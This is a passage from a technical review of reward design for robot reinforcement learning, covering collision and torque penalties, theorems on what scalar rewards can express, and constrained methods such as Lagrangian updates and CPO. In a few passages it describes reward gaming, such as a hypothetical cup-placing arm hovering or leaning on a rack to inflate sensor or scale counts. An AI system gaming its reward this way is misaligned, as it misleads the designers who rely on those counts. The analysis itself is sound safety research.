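Freitag and colleagues did not add a collision penalty at any stage of the curriculum because, in early tests with the mobile robot, it mainly hindered exploration and did not lead to better final policies. A collision still ended the attempt, so the robot lost any reward it would have earned afterwards. This discourages crashing only if the remaining steps would bring positive reward, so the researchers scaled the terms for smooth, well-paced driving to run from −1 to 1 instead of −1 to 0. If every step had reduced its total reward,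 the robot could have ended with a higher total by crashing immediately.

### Penalties that failed to make robots safe

In an early test, *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) trained a simulated seven-joint arm to move its joints as fast as possible without exceeding their position and speed limits. The best solution is to swing each joint back and forth between its limits, so the task rewards the robot for working close to them.

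They compared two kinds of penalty with a method that builds the limits into the robot's actions. The hard penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded a limit. The soft penalty reduced the reward gradually once position or speed passed 50% of its maximum. In the built-in version, a program calculates which accelerations are safe at each moment, including whether the joint will still be able to stop in time, and the policy can choose only among those. The researchers then recorded 1,000 attempts with each trained policy:

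| Method | Decisions per second | Average speed (share of limit) | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in limits | 240 | 0.91 | 0% |
| Soft penalty | 240 | 0.51 | 8.0% |
| Hard penalty | 240 | 0.71 | 52.7% |
| Built-in limits | 20 | 0.88 | 0% |
| Soft penalty | 20 | 0.44 | 1.2% |
| Hard penalty | 20 | 0.58 | 41.5% |

Both penalties made the arm slower, and neither prevented violations. With the hard penalty, joints reached up to 1.69 times their speed limit.

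The two penalties seem to have failed for different reasons. The soft one changed the goal, because it took reward away from an arm moving safely at 80% of the speed limit. The hard one didn't change the goal. A policy that averaged 0.91 without violations would have earned more under the hard penalty than the policy that training found, assuming the reward rises with speed. So the hard-penalty result looks like a failure to learn and is little evidence about the exchange rate. Building the limits in avoided both problems, but this works because a program can calculate a joint's future motion exactly. It can't do the same for a collision with an object whose position it doesn't know.

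A penalty also does nothing until the robot has experienced the harm. *MoDem-V2* (Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in an earlier system, MoDem, which learns from ten demonstrations and then practises by itself, using a learned model to predict the results of its actions. When the researchers used MoDem to make a real arm push a block up a slope, the arm pressed so hard that it triggered a safety fault within its first two practice attempts. The arm already had fixed limits on speed, acceleration and torque (the turning force at each joint). The researchers found such limits hard to set, because tight ones can deny the robot the force it needs and loose ones allow unsafe actions.

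They then tested in simulation whether a penalty on torque would help, using weights across three orders of magnitude on four tasks: pushing on a flat surface, pushing up a slope, picking an object from a bin, and turning a bottle upright in a robot hand. A violation meant exceeding the manufacturer's torque limits or pressing with more than 100 newtons. The penalty sometimes reduced torque later in training, but violations still rose sharply when the robot began to practise, as its success rate fell. On the bottle task, the robot stopped learning.

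More cautious practice did help. In MoDem-V2, the robot at first chooses actions close to the demonstrated ones, then gradually shifts to its own planning, and it avoids plans whose estimated value is uncertain. It had far fewer violations in simulation and learned all four tasks on a real arm, each with about two hours of practice data or less. Moving torque from the reward to a separate cost would not have prevented the early violations either, if the robot still had to learn from experience which actions had a high cost.

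Two students on a Stanford course found that the same penalty can suit one task and ruin another. This is coursework on two simulated tasks, and deserves less weight than the other studies. They had a language model write and refine the rewards, then subtracted a penalty for large commands, abrupt changes of command and rough handling of the object. Success depended on the weight of the penalty:

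| Penalty weight | Pick-and-place success | Sliding success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 47% |
| 1 | 3% | 62% |
| 10 | 3% | 0% |

At a weight of 1, sliding an object to a target became much smoother with almost no loss in task performance. The rate of abrupt changes fell from 14.3% to 4.8%, and the rate of overly large commands from 11.9% to 2.9%. In pick-and-place, the same weight nearly eliminated abrupt changes, but the arm hardly ever completed the task, and overly large commands rose from 15.5% to 59.2%. The students suggest that grasping and lifting need the corrective movements that the penalty discourages.

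The penalised reward for pick-and-place still had a correlation of 0.99 with success, so the rare successful attempts scored higher than the failures. That again suggests that training failed to find the intended behaviour. The sliding results don't follow a steady pattern, since a weight of 0.1 did worse than a weight of 1, so some of the differences may be chance.

### When a larger penalty buys no extra distance

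Sometimes a penalty fails because of its shape, and changing its weight does little. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach a target behind two pillars that it could not see. The pillars stood in roughly the same places each attempt, so the arm could learn where they were by trial and error. The arm lost 0.05 reward for every step and another 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. Ignoring the other terms, the penalty for a step inside a pillar therefore equaled the penalty for four steps of detour.

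Hao then raised the collision penalty to 5 and to 10. At 10, one step inside a pillar cost as much as 200 steps of detour, twice the maximum length of an attempt. For comparison, another version kept the penalty at 0.2 and added a second penalty that grew as the arm came within 8 centimetres of a pillar. All versions trained with pillars 30 millimetres in radius. The test then used pillars of up to 55 millimetres, without telling the arm that they had grown:

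| Reward | Closest approach to a 30 mm pillar | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Penalty 0.2 plus proximity term | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

A collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar, so it is the same whether the arm passes 1 millimetre or 50 millimetres away. The penalty for each step favours the shorter path. Raising the collision penalty lowers the reward for touching the pillar but gives the arm little incentive to keep its distance. The proximity term does provide that incentive, and all 30 training runs with it succeeded safely at least half the time with the largest pillars. Without it, only one of ten runs with a collision penalty of 5 did so, and two of ten with a penalty of 10.

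With pillars of the original size, the larger penalty of 10 did cut the share of attempts with a collision, from 6.5% to 1.0%. The proximity term made paths about 19% longer, and at the end of training the arm reached 93.5% of its targets instead of 99.0%. Hao tested only two larger penalties, on one simulated task.

The successful version is still a weighted sum. It does better because it measures distance as well as contact, so separate objectives were not necessary here. Separating them would not have been enough either because, as Hao points out, a method that limits a collision cost accounts for clearance only if the designer includes clearance in that cost. The study didn't test such a method.

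### Cases where penalties and fixed weights work

Penalties can also make learning both faster and safer. In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to insert a square peg into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. Gentle contact was allowed, and only contact that exceeded a force limit counted as a collision. The arm received a reward of 200 for completing the task and a penalty of 10 for a safety violation. The researchers trained each of eight versions of the controller three times with this penalty and three times without it.

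The penalty reduced collisions during training in all eight versions. The paper's percentages overstate the effect because they divide by the smaller collision count. In the most favourable case, collisions fell from 392 to 183, a reduction of 53%, which the paper reports as a 115% difference. Relative to the count without the penalty, the reductions range from 1% to 53%, and total collisions across the eight versions fell by 31%. The robot also learned faster. One version passed a reward of 100 after about 12,000 steps with the penalty and about 20,000 without it.

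Several features of this experiment may explain why the penalty did not stop the robot from exploring. The penalty was small compared with the reward for finishing. A conventional controller was already pushing the peg towards the hole, so the robot could not easily settle into standing still. Most importantly, a collision ended the attempt in both conditions, so the robot had to avoid collisions to succeed even without the penalty. The reward for one completed insertion would offset the penalties for 20 violations, but the robot could not make that trade because it could not complete an insertion after a collision.

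However, it did not eliminate collisions. Two versions trained on a real arm to fit a metal ring onto a bolt still averaged 34 and 45 collisions per training session.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that weights need not be finely tuned. It uses the same reward and weights for six kinds of task, including screwing in a table leg, inserting a drawer and stacking cubes. Success has a weight of 1, and closeness to the object and closeness to the goal each have a weight of 0.1. Large actions, abrupt changes and fast joint movements carry penalties with weights between 0.0001 and 0.01, and an invalid or unsafe state carries a penalty of 100. In simulation, the resulting policies succeeded in 95% of attempts to insert a peg, 94% of attempts to screw in the table leg and 90% of attempts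 to insert the drawer.

Yin and colleagues report that moderate changes to these weights made little difference, but they give no figures. They credit the starting positions instead. In their method, OmniReset, some attempts begin with the gripper far from the object, some with it about to touch the object or already holding it, and some with the object almost in place. As a result, some attempts succeed from early in training. This fits the explanation that standing still is a local optimum, since a penalty is less likely to discourage all movement if some movements already lead to success.

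Yin and colleagues measured how well the robot learned its tasks under different weights, but not how its contact forces or collisions changed, so their finding doesn't show that the exchange rate between success and harm is unimportant. They also relied on more than the reward to make the policies safe on a real arm. They narrowed the range of the wrist joints in simulation and surrounded the wrist camera with an invisible buffer so that the robot would learn to keep the camera away from obstacles. Once a policy had mastered its task, they gradually reduced the size of its movements, especially vertical ones, to prevent excessive force. They limited torque only on the real arm, because doing so during training had interfered with learning.

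## What a single number can and cannot express

In the cup-placing example, no fixed penalty per hard contact made Medium the best behaviour. This seems to contradict a founding idea of reinforcement learning, that one reward signal can capture any goal. Theorists have since worked out which goals a single number can capture, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a goal.

### The reward hypothesis and its critics

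Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis equates "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" with maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further, proposing that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all its abilities, including perception, language and social skill. They argued that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. They preferred this general formulation to specialised methods for multiple objectives because a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

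Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reversed that last argument. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles several rewards also handles one, but not the reverse. They agree that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but they argue that weighted combinations cannot pick out every trade-off a person might want, and that a strict priority of one objective over another cannot be reduced to a single number. They also expect priorities to change. A robot that has learned about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its owner starts to care more about energy than speed, but a robot that has seen only the total has no basis for adapting.

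The rest of Vamplew and colleagues' case concerns safety. Silver and his co-authors imagine an agent that earns 1 for every round pebble it collects and eventually learns to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation in order to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They consider the unrestricted pursuit of one quantity dangerous because people rarely specify a reward correctly at the first attempt. With separate objectives, engineers can find out after an accident which trade-off the robot made, and choose another. The robot can also stop or ask for help when it is unsure which trade-off people want. Vamplew and colleagues admit that none of this guarantees that a superhuman AI would be manageable.

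### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither affirmed nor rejected the hypothesis but looked for the exact conditions under which it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history records everything the robot observed and did, and between lotteries that produce one history or another by chance. A scalar reward reproduces these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

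- Completeness: the designer can compare any two lotteries, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

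The first four are the classical axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they are enough to give every complete history a numerical value. The fifth lets us divide that value into Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current step, with the axiom's factor as the discount. Without the fifth axiom, the reward for a step might depend on everything before it. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

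They point out that constrained goals can violate both independence and continuity, and the cup-placing arm shows how. Suppose the designer wants as many placements as possible with an average of at most 0.3 hard contacts a minute, and the arm may pick a behaviour at random at the start of each shift:

| Choice | Placements per minute | Hard contacts per minute | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
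| Fast | 10 | 0.5 | No |
| Medium | 7.5 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Half Fast, half Slow | 8 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Half Medium, half Slow | 6.75 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 60% Fast, 40% Slow | 8.4 | 0.3 | Yes |

The designer prefers Medium to Fast because Fast breaks the limit. The independence axiom then requires them to prefer an equal mix of Medium and Slow to an equal mix of Fast and Slow. But both mixes respect the limit, and the one with Fast places more cups, so the designer prefers that one, which violates the axiom.

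Continuity fails at the limit. The 60/40 mixture is better than Medium, and Medium is better than Fast, so continuity requires some blend of the 60/40 mixture and Fast to be exactly as good as Medium. But adding any Fast to the mixture raises the average above 0.3, so every such blend ranks below Medium.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that a goal like this is irrational because it makes the right conduct in one shift depend on what the arm does in others. Sometimes the designer wants that dependence. If hard contacts wear out the gripper and the maintenance budget covers a certain number a year, gentle shifts leave room for rough ones. But if each hard contact might injure someone, earlier gentleness doesn't excuse it, and a fixed penalty per contact or a ban may describe the designer's concern better than an average limit.

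Attitudes to risk can violate the fifth axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to add either 0 or 1. If it cares enough about a predictable total, it should choose the opposite of what it received, which makes the total always 1. Its best action therefore depends on the first outcome, so no policy based only on the current state can be optimal. Adding the first outcome to the state solves the problem.

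### Why only weighted sums fit

Robot designers usually start from several rewards and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked which rules a single reward can replace. Let Jᵢ(π) be the expected return of policy π under the i-th reward. A rule such as "keep contacts under the limit, then maximise placements" takes these returns and ranks all policies. Skalse and Abate proved that if some scalar Markovian reward produces the same ranking in the same environment, the ranking must come from a weighted sum:

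$$J(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,J_i(\pi)$$

As in the theorem on hackable proxies, the reason is that expected return is linear in a policy's visit counts. The rule uses only the k returns, so two policies with the same k returns must tie, and the scalar return can change only if at least one of the k returns does. A linear function with that property is a weighted sum of the k linear functions. Real policies cover only part of the space of visit counts, but small variations within that part are enough to extend the argument to the whole space. Skalse and Abate note the similarity to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

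A weighted sum cannot express any rule that ranks a random mixture of two behaviours above both of them, because it scores the mixture between the two. A limit on contacts is such a rule. Under it, the 60/40 mixture ranks above Slow because it places more cups, and above Fast because Fast breaks the limit.

Worst-case objectives fail in the same way. Suppose the arm serves two racks, and one behaviour places 10 cups a minute on the left rack while another places 10 on the right. If the designer scores each behaviour by the number of cups per minute on the rack that gets fewer, each scores 0 and an even mixture scores 5. The mixture also scores higher if the designer counts the racks that get at least 4 cups a minute, because each behaviour meets that threshold on one rack and the mixture meets it on both.

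Suppose instead that the designer ranks policies strictly by how few hard contacts they make and uses placements only to break ties. Medium makes 0.3 contacts a minute, and a mixture of 60.1% Fast and 39.9% Slow makes 0.3005, so the designer prefers Medium even though the mixture places 0.904 more cups a minute. A weighted sum ranks Medium higher only if its penalty for a contact exceeds 0.904 / 0.0005, or about 1,800 placements. If the contact rates were closer still, the penalty would have to be larger, so no finite penalty ranks every pair correctly.

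Skalse and Abate list exceptions, but in these cases the rule makes no real difference because only one reward matters. This happens when every policy satisfies a limit or none can exceed it, when one return is always the lowest, or when all the rewards rank policies in the same or exactly opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate also contradict Silver and his co-authors on risk. People often prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this preference by applying a curved utility function to the outcome. Skalse and Abate proved that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no scalar Markovian reward has a return that equals a standard risk-averse function of another reward's return for every conceivable history. A reward that matches in a particular environment may exist, but the designer would need to know that environment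 in detail to construct it.

An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" poses a related difficulty because it concerns what the robot could do, not what it does. An ordinary reward can express this instruction for any one known environment, but no single reward can express it for all environments. This is a drawback for a robot that trains in simulation and then works somewhere slightly different.

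### Whether the whole ranking matters

All these results concern the ranking of every policy, including bad ones. A single number can be enough if the designer cares only about which policy comes first. In the priority example, any penalty above 8 makes Slow the best behaviour, as the designer wanted.

Skalse and Abate concede that a single-number reward can make any deterministic, stationary policy optimal. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, and a stationary policy doesn't change over time. The reward is 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other action. But the designer must already know the policy to write this reward, and so has little need of reinforcement learning.

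They insist on the whole ranking mainly because training on a real robotics problem hardly ever finds the optimal policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) adopt the same standard for the same reason in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They compared 17 ways of stating an objective, from scalar rewards to logical formulas, and argue that none is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods.

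This is a sound reason to look beyond the optimum, but the standard is strict, because one misranked pair of policies makes an objective inexpressible even if the difference is trivial. With a penalty of 2,000 placements per contact, the weighted sum misranks only behaviours whose contact rates differ by less than 0.0005 a minute, or one contact in 33 hours, which few designers would mind. A more serious objection to such a penalty is that an untrained arm might respond by standing still. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer can lose by approximating an inexpressible objective with a scalar.

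### An optimum that no weights single out

For some constrained problems, no weighted sum of the rewards produces the optimal policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, and has a base, R₀. From the base it must go to one of the regions. From a region it can stay or return to base. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at base.

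If the robot chooses between its two available actions with equal probability at every step, it spends a third of its time in each place. This meets both requirements and leaves the largest possible share of time for the base.

Now replace the requirements with a weighted reward that pays 1 for a step at base, λ₁ for a step in R₁ and λ₂ for a step in R₂:

| Weights | What the best policy does | Result |
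|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returns to base as soon as it can | Half the time at base, so at least one region gets too little |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stays in R₁ | R₂ gets no time |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stays in R₂ | R₁ gets no time |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything | Every policy earns the same |

Other combinations, such as one weight at 1 and the other below 1, also fail. The right policy is optimal only when both weights are 1, but then every other policy is optimal too, so the reward can't be used to choose between them.

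The cup-placing arm has the same problem. Its best option under the limit of 0.3 is the 60/40 mixture of Fast and Slow, which beats Medium. At a penalty weight of 8, Fast, Slow and every mixture of the two tie, and at any other weight either Fast or Slow is best.

The remedy that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose is to let the weights keep changing while the robot works, and to let the policy see them. They treat each weight as a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the robot falls short of a requirement and falls while it exceeds it. For the monitoring robot, the update after each short period is

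$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\left(\text{share of time in } R_i - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)\right)$$

where η is a step size. During training, the robot practises with many different values of the multipliers and learns the best policy for each. During operation it receives the current multipliers as part of its state. When it has neglected R₁, λ₁ climbs above 1 and the robot stays in R₁. Later λ₁ drops and the robot leaves. The multiplier works as a memory of how far behind the robot is.

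Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the long-run averages then satisfy every requirement with probability 1, and that the reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. The proof assumes, among other things, that some policy satisfies every requirement by some margin, and that training has found the best policy for each setting of the multipliers. In a simulation of the three-place problem, the robot's policy in R₁ alternated between always staying and always leaving. Neither policy was right by itself, but alternating between them kept the robot in R₁ for one third of the time on average.

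This guarantee applies only to averages. The cup-placing arm would work fast for a while, then slowly, and would exceed 0.3 contacts a minute throughout each fast period. That is acceptable for a wear budget but not for a limit that must hold at every moment. An engineer also cannot stop the updates and keep the last policy, since it might be the one that always works fast.

Memory can also extend what an ordinary reward can express. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalise only attempts whose total exceeds the limit. Suppose the cup-placing arm must keep to one behaviour per shift, contacts come at a steady rate, and the arm loses 6 per contact in any shift that averages more than 0.3. Fast then earns 10 − 6 × 0.5 = 7, Slow earns 6, and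 Medium, which incurs no penalty, earns 7.5. Medium is now the best behaviour, which no fixed penalty on every contact could achieve.

Jiang and colleagues give a formula for a penalty large enough to keep the average cost within its limit, but they do not guarantee the highest reward the limit allows. In the example, the arm makes 7.5 placements, while the 60/40 mixture would give 8.4 with the same average number of contacts. The formula also gives no finite penalty if some policy can incur a cost exactly equal to the limit on every attempt.

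### When a large enough penalty is enough

A single reward works much better when the designer allows no harm than when some is allowed, as in the examples so far. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which certain states, such as a fall or a crash, count as failures. It proves that if the penalty for failure is above some finite threshold, then from any state where failure can still be avoided, every optimal policy avoids it and earns the highest reward possible for a policy that never fails.

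The penalty for failure must be large enough to make every path into unavoidable failure worth less than any safe alternative. If the failure comes T steps after it becomes unavoidable, discounting multiplies the penalty by γᵀ, so the designer must make it 1/γᵀ times larger to compensate. At the settings in *CoorDex*, a reward five seconds away keeps about 5% of its weight, so a failure that takes five seconds requires a penalty about 20 times larger.

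The threshold also depends on the other terms in the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to hold its orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the satellite earned a reward of 1 at the exact target and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero was enough. When it earned 1 for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, because the satellite could collect reward on its way to failure. A reward that discouraged high speed and heavy thruster use required a penalty of 136.

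These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The system must be deterministic, failure must follow within a bounded time once it is unavoidable, and the designer must allow no risk. The proof also applies to exact values, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still works when a neural network approximates those values.

The paper gives an example in which the designer allows some risk. One action is safe and earns nothing, while the other earns a reward but leads to failure. A limit on risk lets the robot take the second action with probability 0.1. If the designer uses a penalty instead, the best policy always takes that action when the penalty is below 10 and never takes it when the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, all probabilities tie, as in the monitoring problem.

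Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance, which makes it impossible in some environments to avoid all harm. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of reaching an unsafe state as small as possible. Their threshold for the penalty is

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

or −R_min if that is larger. R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. D is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to finish from any starting point. C measures how much the robot's choices affect its chance of ending safely. If rewards range from −1 to 0, D is 100 steps and C is 0.1, the penalty must exceed 1,000. As C approaches zero, the required penalty grows without limit.

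The theory assumes that an unsafe state ends the attempt, that the task is to reach a goal, and that there is no discounting. Read literally, the definition of C gives zero whenever two different policies are equally safe from every starting point, and the theorem then doesn't apply. A smaller penalty is sometimes enough in the four-state example from Nangue Tasse and colleagues, although they state that every smaller penalty leads to unsafe optimal policies. D and C are hard to measure, so their practical method estimates the penalty during training from the difference between the highest and lowest values the robot has predicted.

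The two sets of results are compatible. A single reward can rule out hard contacts, but it cannot produce the most placements possible under a limit that applies on average. The penalty results also concern optimal policies, so they do not cover an arm that learns to stand still early in training.

### Limits of vector rewards

A vector reward, which consists of separate rewards with a limit on each, can express more than a single number can, but not everything. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) considers a designer who sorts a finite list of policies into good and bad. A vector reward succeeds if every good policy meets all the limits and every bad policy misses at least one. Miura proved that such a reward exists if and only if no bad policy is equivalent to a random mixture of good ones.

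Suppose the designer of the cup-placing arm would accept either Fast or Slow, but not an arm that picks one at random each shift, because people nearby need to know what to expect. The randomizing arm's expected return on every reward lies between those of Fast and Slow. So if both meet every limit, the randomizing arm does too, however many rewards the designer adds.

This problem disappears with deterministic policies. A suitable vector reward always exists as long as no good policy behaves identically to a bad one, although it may need as many entries as there are bad policies. One of Miura's examples has two states and two actions, and the designer accepts only the two policies that take different actions in the two states. Any scalar reward that makes both of these optimal also makes the other two optimal. The designer can exclude the other two with two limits on the discounted number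 of times the robot takes the second action, a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 8. A policy that never takes that action scores 0, and one that always takes it scores 10.

### Inexpressible and gameable objectives

None of these theorems is about gaming. They take each reward as given and ask whether one number can rank the combinations correctly. Whether the count of placements matches the cups on the rack doesn't enter into it. For the cup-placing arm, the two questions have independent answers:

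| Objective | Can a scalar reward express it? | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Most placements by the sensor's count | Yes | Hovering |
| Most placements by weight | Yes | Fast |
| Most placements by the sensor's count, with at most 0.3 hard contacts a minute | No | Hovering |
| Most placements by weight, with at most 0.3 hard contacts a minute | No | 60% Fast, 40% Slow |

Whether the arm games the objective depends on how the objective counts placements, and whether a scalar can express the objective depends on the limit on hard contacts. The one connection is that a designer who replaces an inexpressible objective with a scalar must rank some policies wrongly or treat some unequal policies as equal, and the arm might learn to exploit the difference between the scalar and the objective. Its placements would still be real, but it would make too few of them or too many hard contacts.

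An objective that no scalar reward can express can even be easier to game. Suppose the arm has both a sensor and a scale, and leaning on the rack makes the scale count 20 placements a minute while the sensor counts none. If the designer rewards the smaller of the two counts each minute, Hovering and leaning both earn 0. This is an ordinary scalar reward, as long as the state includes the counts so far in that minute. Suppose the designer instead ranks policies by the smaller of the two long-run averages, which no scalar reward can express. An arm that spends half its time hovering and half leaning then averages 10 on both counts and ties with Fast, although it leaves the rack empty.

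The theorems therefore support only part of Vamplew and colleagues' safety argument. They confirm that a fixed weighted sum cannot enforce every limit or priority a designer might want, but not that separate objectives make a misspecified reward less likely. Vamplew and colleagues offer arguments for that second claim, but no proof or experiment. Separate signals could still help people notice gaming. If a scale has been installed, an engineer who sees 20 placements from the sensor and none from the scale knows that something is wrong.

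## Training with separate costs and limits

A limit on hard contacts can express a goal that no fixed penalty can, but the designer still needs an algorithm that trains the robot to respect it. Most such algorithms work on a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with one or more costs added, each with its own limit. Let J_r(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, J_i(π) its expected total of the i-th cost, and d_i the limit on that cost. The problem is

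$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)\le d_i\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,k$$

The limits apply to averages over many attempts, so a single attempt may exceed d_i.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed separate costs with limits as the standard way to state safety requirements in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They argued that a designer cannot predict which penalty weight will lead to an acceptable level of harm, but can state that level directly. They also pointed out that below some level, reducing harm further usually stops making a system meaningfully safer. A limit can mark that level, whereas a fixed penalty applies to every contact, however few there are.

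### One training cycle

The most common method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. With one cost, the algorithm works on the function

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

and looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible when the Lagrange multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, is whatever makes L smallest. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ makes L as low as one likes. Such a policy therefore can't be the solution.

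In practice, training repeats four steps:

1. The robot makes a batch of attempts with its current policy, and the program records the reward and the cost of every step separately.
2. Two neural networks learn from these records, one to predict future reward and the other to predict future cost. The program uses them to estimate how much more reward (A_r) and how much more cost (A_c) each action led to than expected.
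3. An algorithm such as PPO makes actions with a high value of A_r − λA_c more probable.
4. The program compares the average cost of the batch with the limit and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\bigr)$$

The third step still uses a weighted sum, as a fixed penalty does, but in the fourth step the program adjusts the weight using the measured cost. The designer chooses the limit instead of the weight, but also has to choose the step size η and a starting value for λ.

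### The cup-placing arm under a limit

Suppose the limit is 0.3 hard contacts a minute, η is 1 and λ starts at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each policy update finds the best behaviour for the current λ.

At first hard contacts carry no penalty, so the arm works Fast and makes 0.5 contacts a minute. That is 0.2 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.2 per update. After about 40 updates it passes 8, and Slow becomes the best behaviour. Slow makes no hard contacts, so λ falls by 0.3 and Fast becomes best again. From then on λ stays near 8, which means that the rises and falls must cancel. If p is the share of updates in which the arm works Fast,

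$$0.2\,p=0.3\,(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.6$$

The arm therefore settles on the 60/40 mixture of Fast and Slow, with 8.4 placements and exactly 0.3 hard contacts a minute.

The value 8 is the number of placements the arm gains per additional contact allowed at the limit. If the designer raised the limit by 0.1, the arm could work Fast 80% of the time and place 0.8 more cups a minute. With the faster motors that let Fast place 13 cups a minute, λ would rise to 14, and the arm would still average 0.3 contacts. With a fixed weight of 10, the same motors led the arm to work Fast all the time. The limit therefore keeps average harm from rising when the task reward increases.

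As with Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' changing weights, though, the arm still exceeds 0.3 contacts a minute whenever it works Fast. The best policy also averages the full 0.3, even if the designer meant that limit as an emergency maximum, because an arm averaging 0.2 could place more cups by working Fast more often.

The arm also exceeded the limit in each of the first 40 or so updates. A larger η would shorten this phase but make λ swing more widely afterwards. A real neural network adds to the swings because it changes only a little at each update, so it may still be moving towards Slow after λ has dropped below 8.

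Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, attribute such overshoots to penalties that depend only on the cost so far. Their method adds a prediction of the cost still to come and multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the total. With a limit of 25 and the settings in their example, the factor is close to 1 for most totals below the limit, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. They designed the method for positive rewards. In a task that gives −1 for every step until the robot finishes, a step with a predicted total of 26 would earn +2, so the robot would gain by breaking the limit.

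### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep the cost within its limit at every update instead of correcting it afterwards. Jain, Kolb and Ravichandar (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, write the update from an old policy π to a new one π′ as

$$\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,A_r(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')\bigr]\le\delta,\quad J_c(\pi')\le d$$

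The first expression uses attempts made with the old policy to estimate how much reward the new one would gain. D_KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and δ limits that difference so that the estimates are reliable. The last condition requires the new policy's estimated cost to be within the limit.

CPO calculates the penalty weight from scratch at each update, so it doesn't have to raise a multiplier over many rounds. If the cup-placing arm started with Slow, CPO would increase the share of Fast in small steps and stop when it predicted 0.3 contacts a minute. In principle, the arm would again place 8.4 cups, since CPO solves the same problem. Changing the algorithm doesn't remove the allowance for averages or the incentive to use all of it, because both come from the CMDP.

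### First comparisons in simulation

Ray and colleagues also released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing these methods. A simple wheeled or sliding robot, or a four-legged one called Doggo, has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas and objects. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is an average of 25 such steps per 1,000-step episode.

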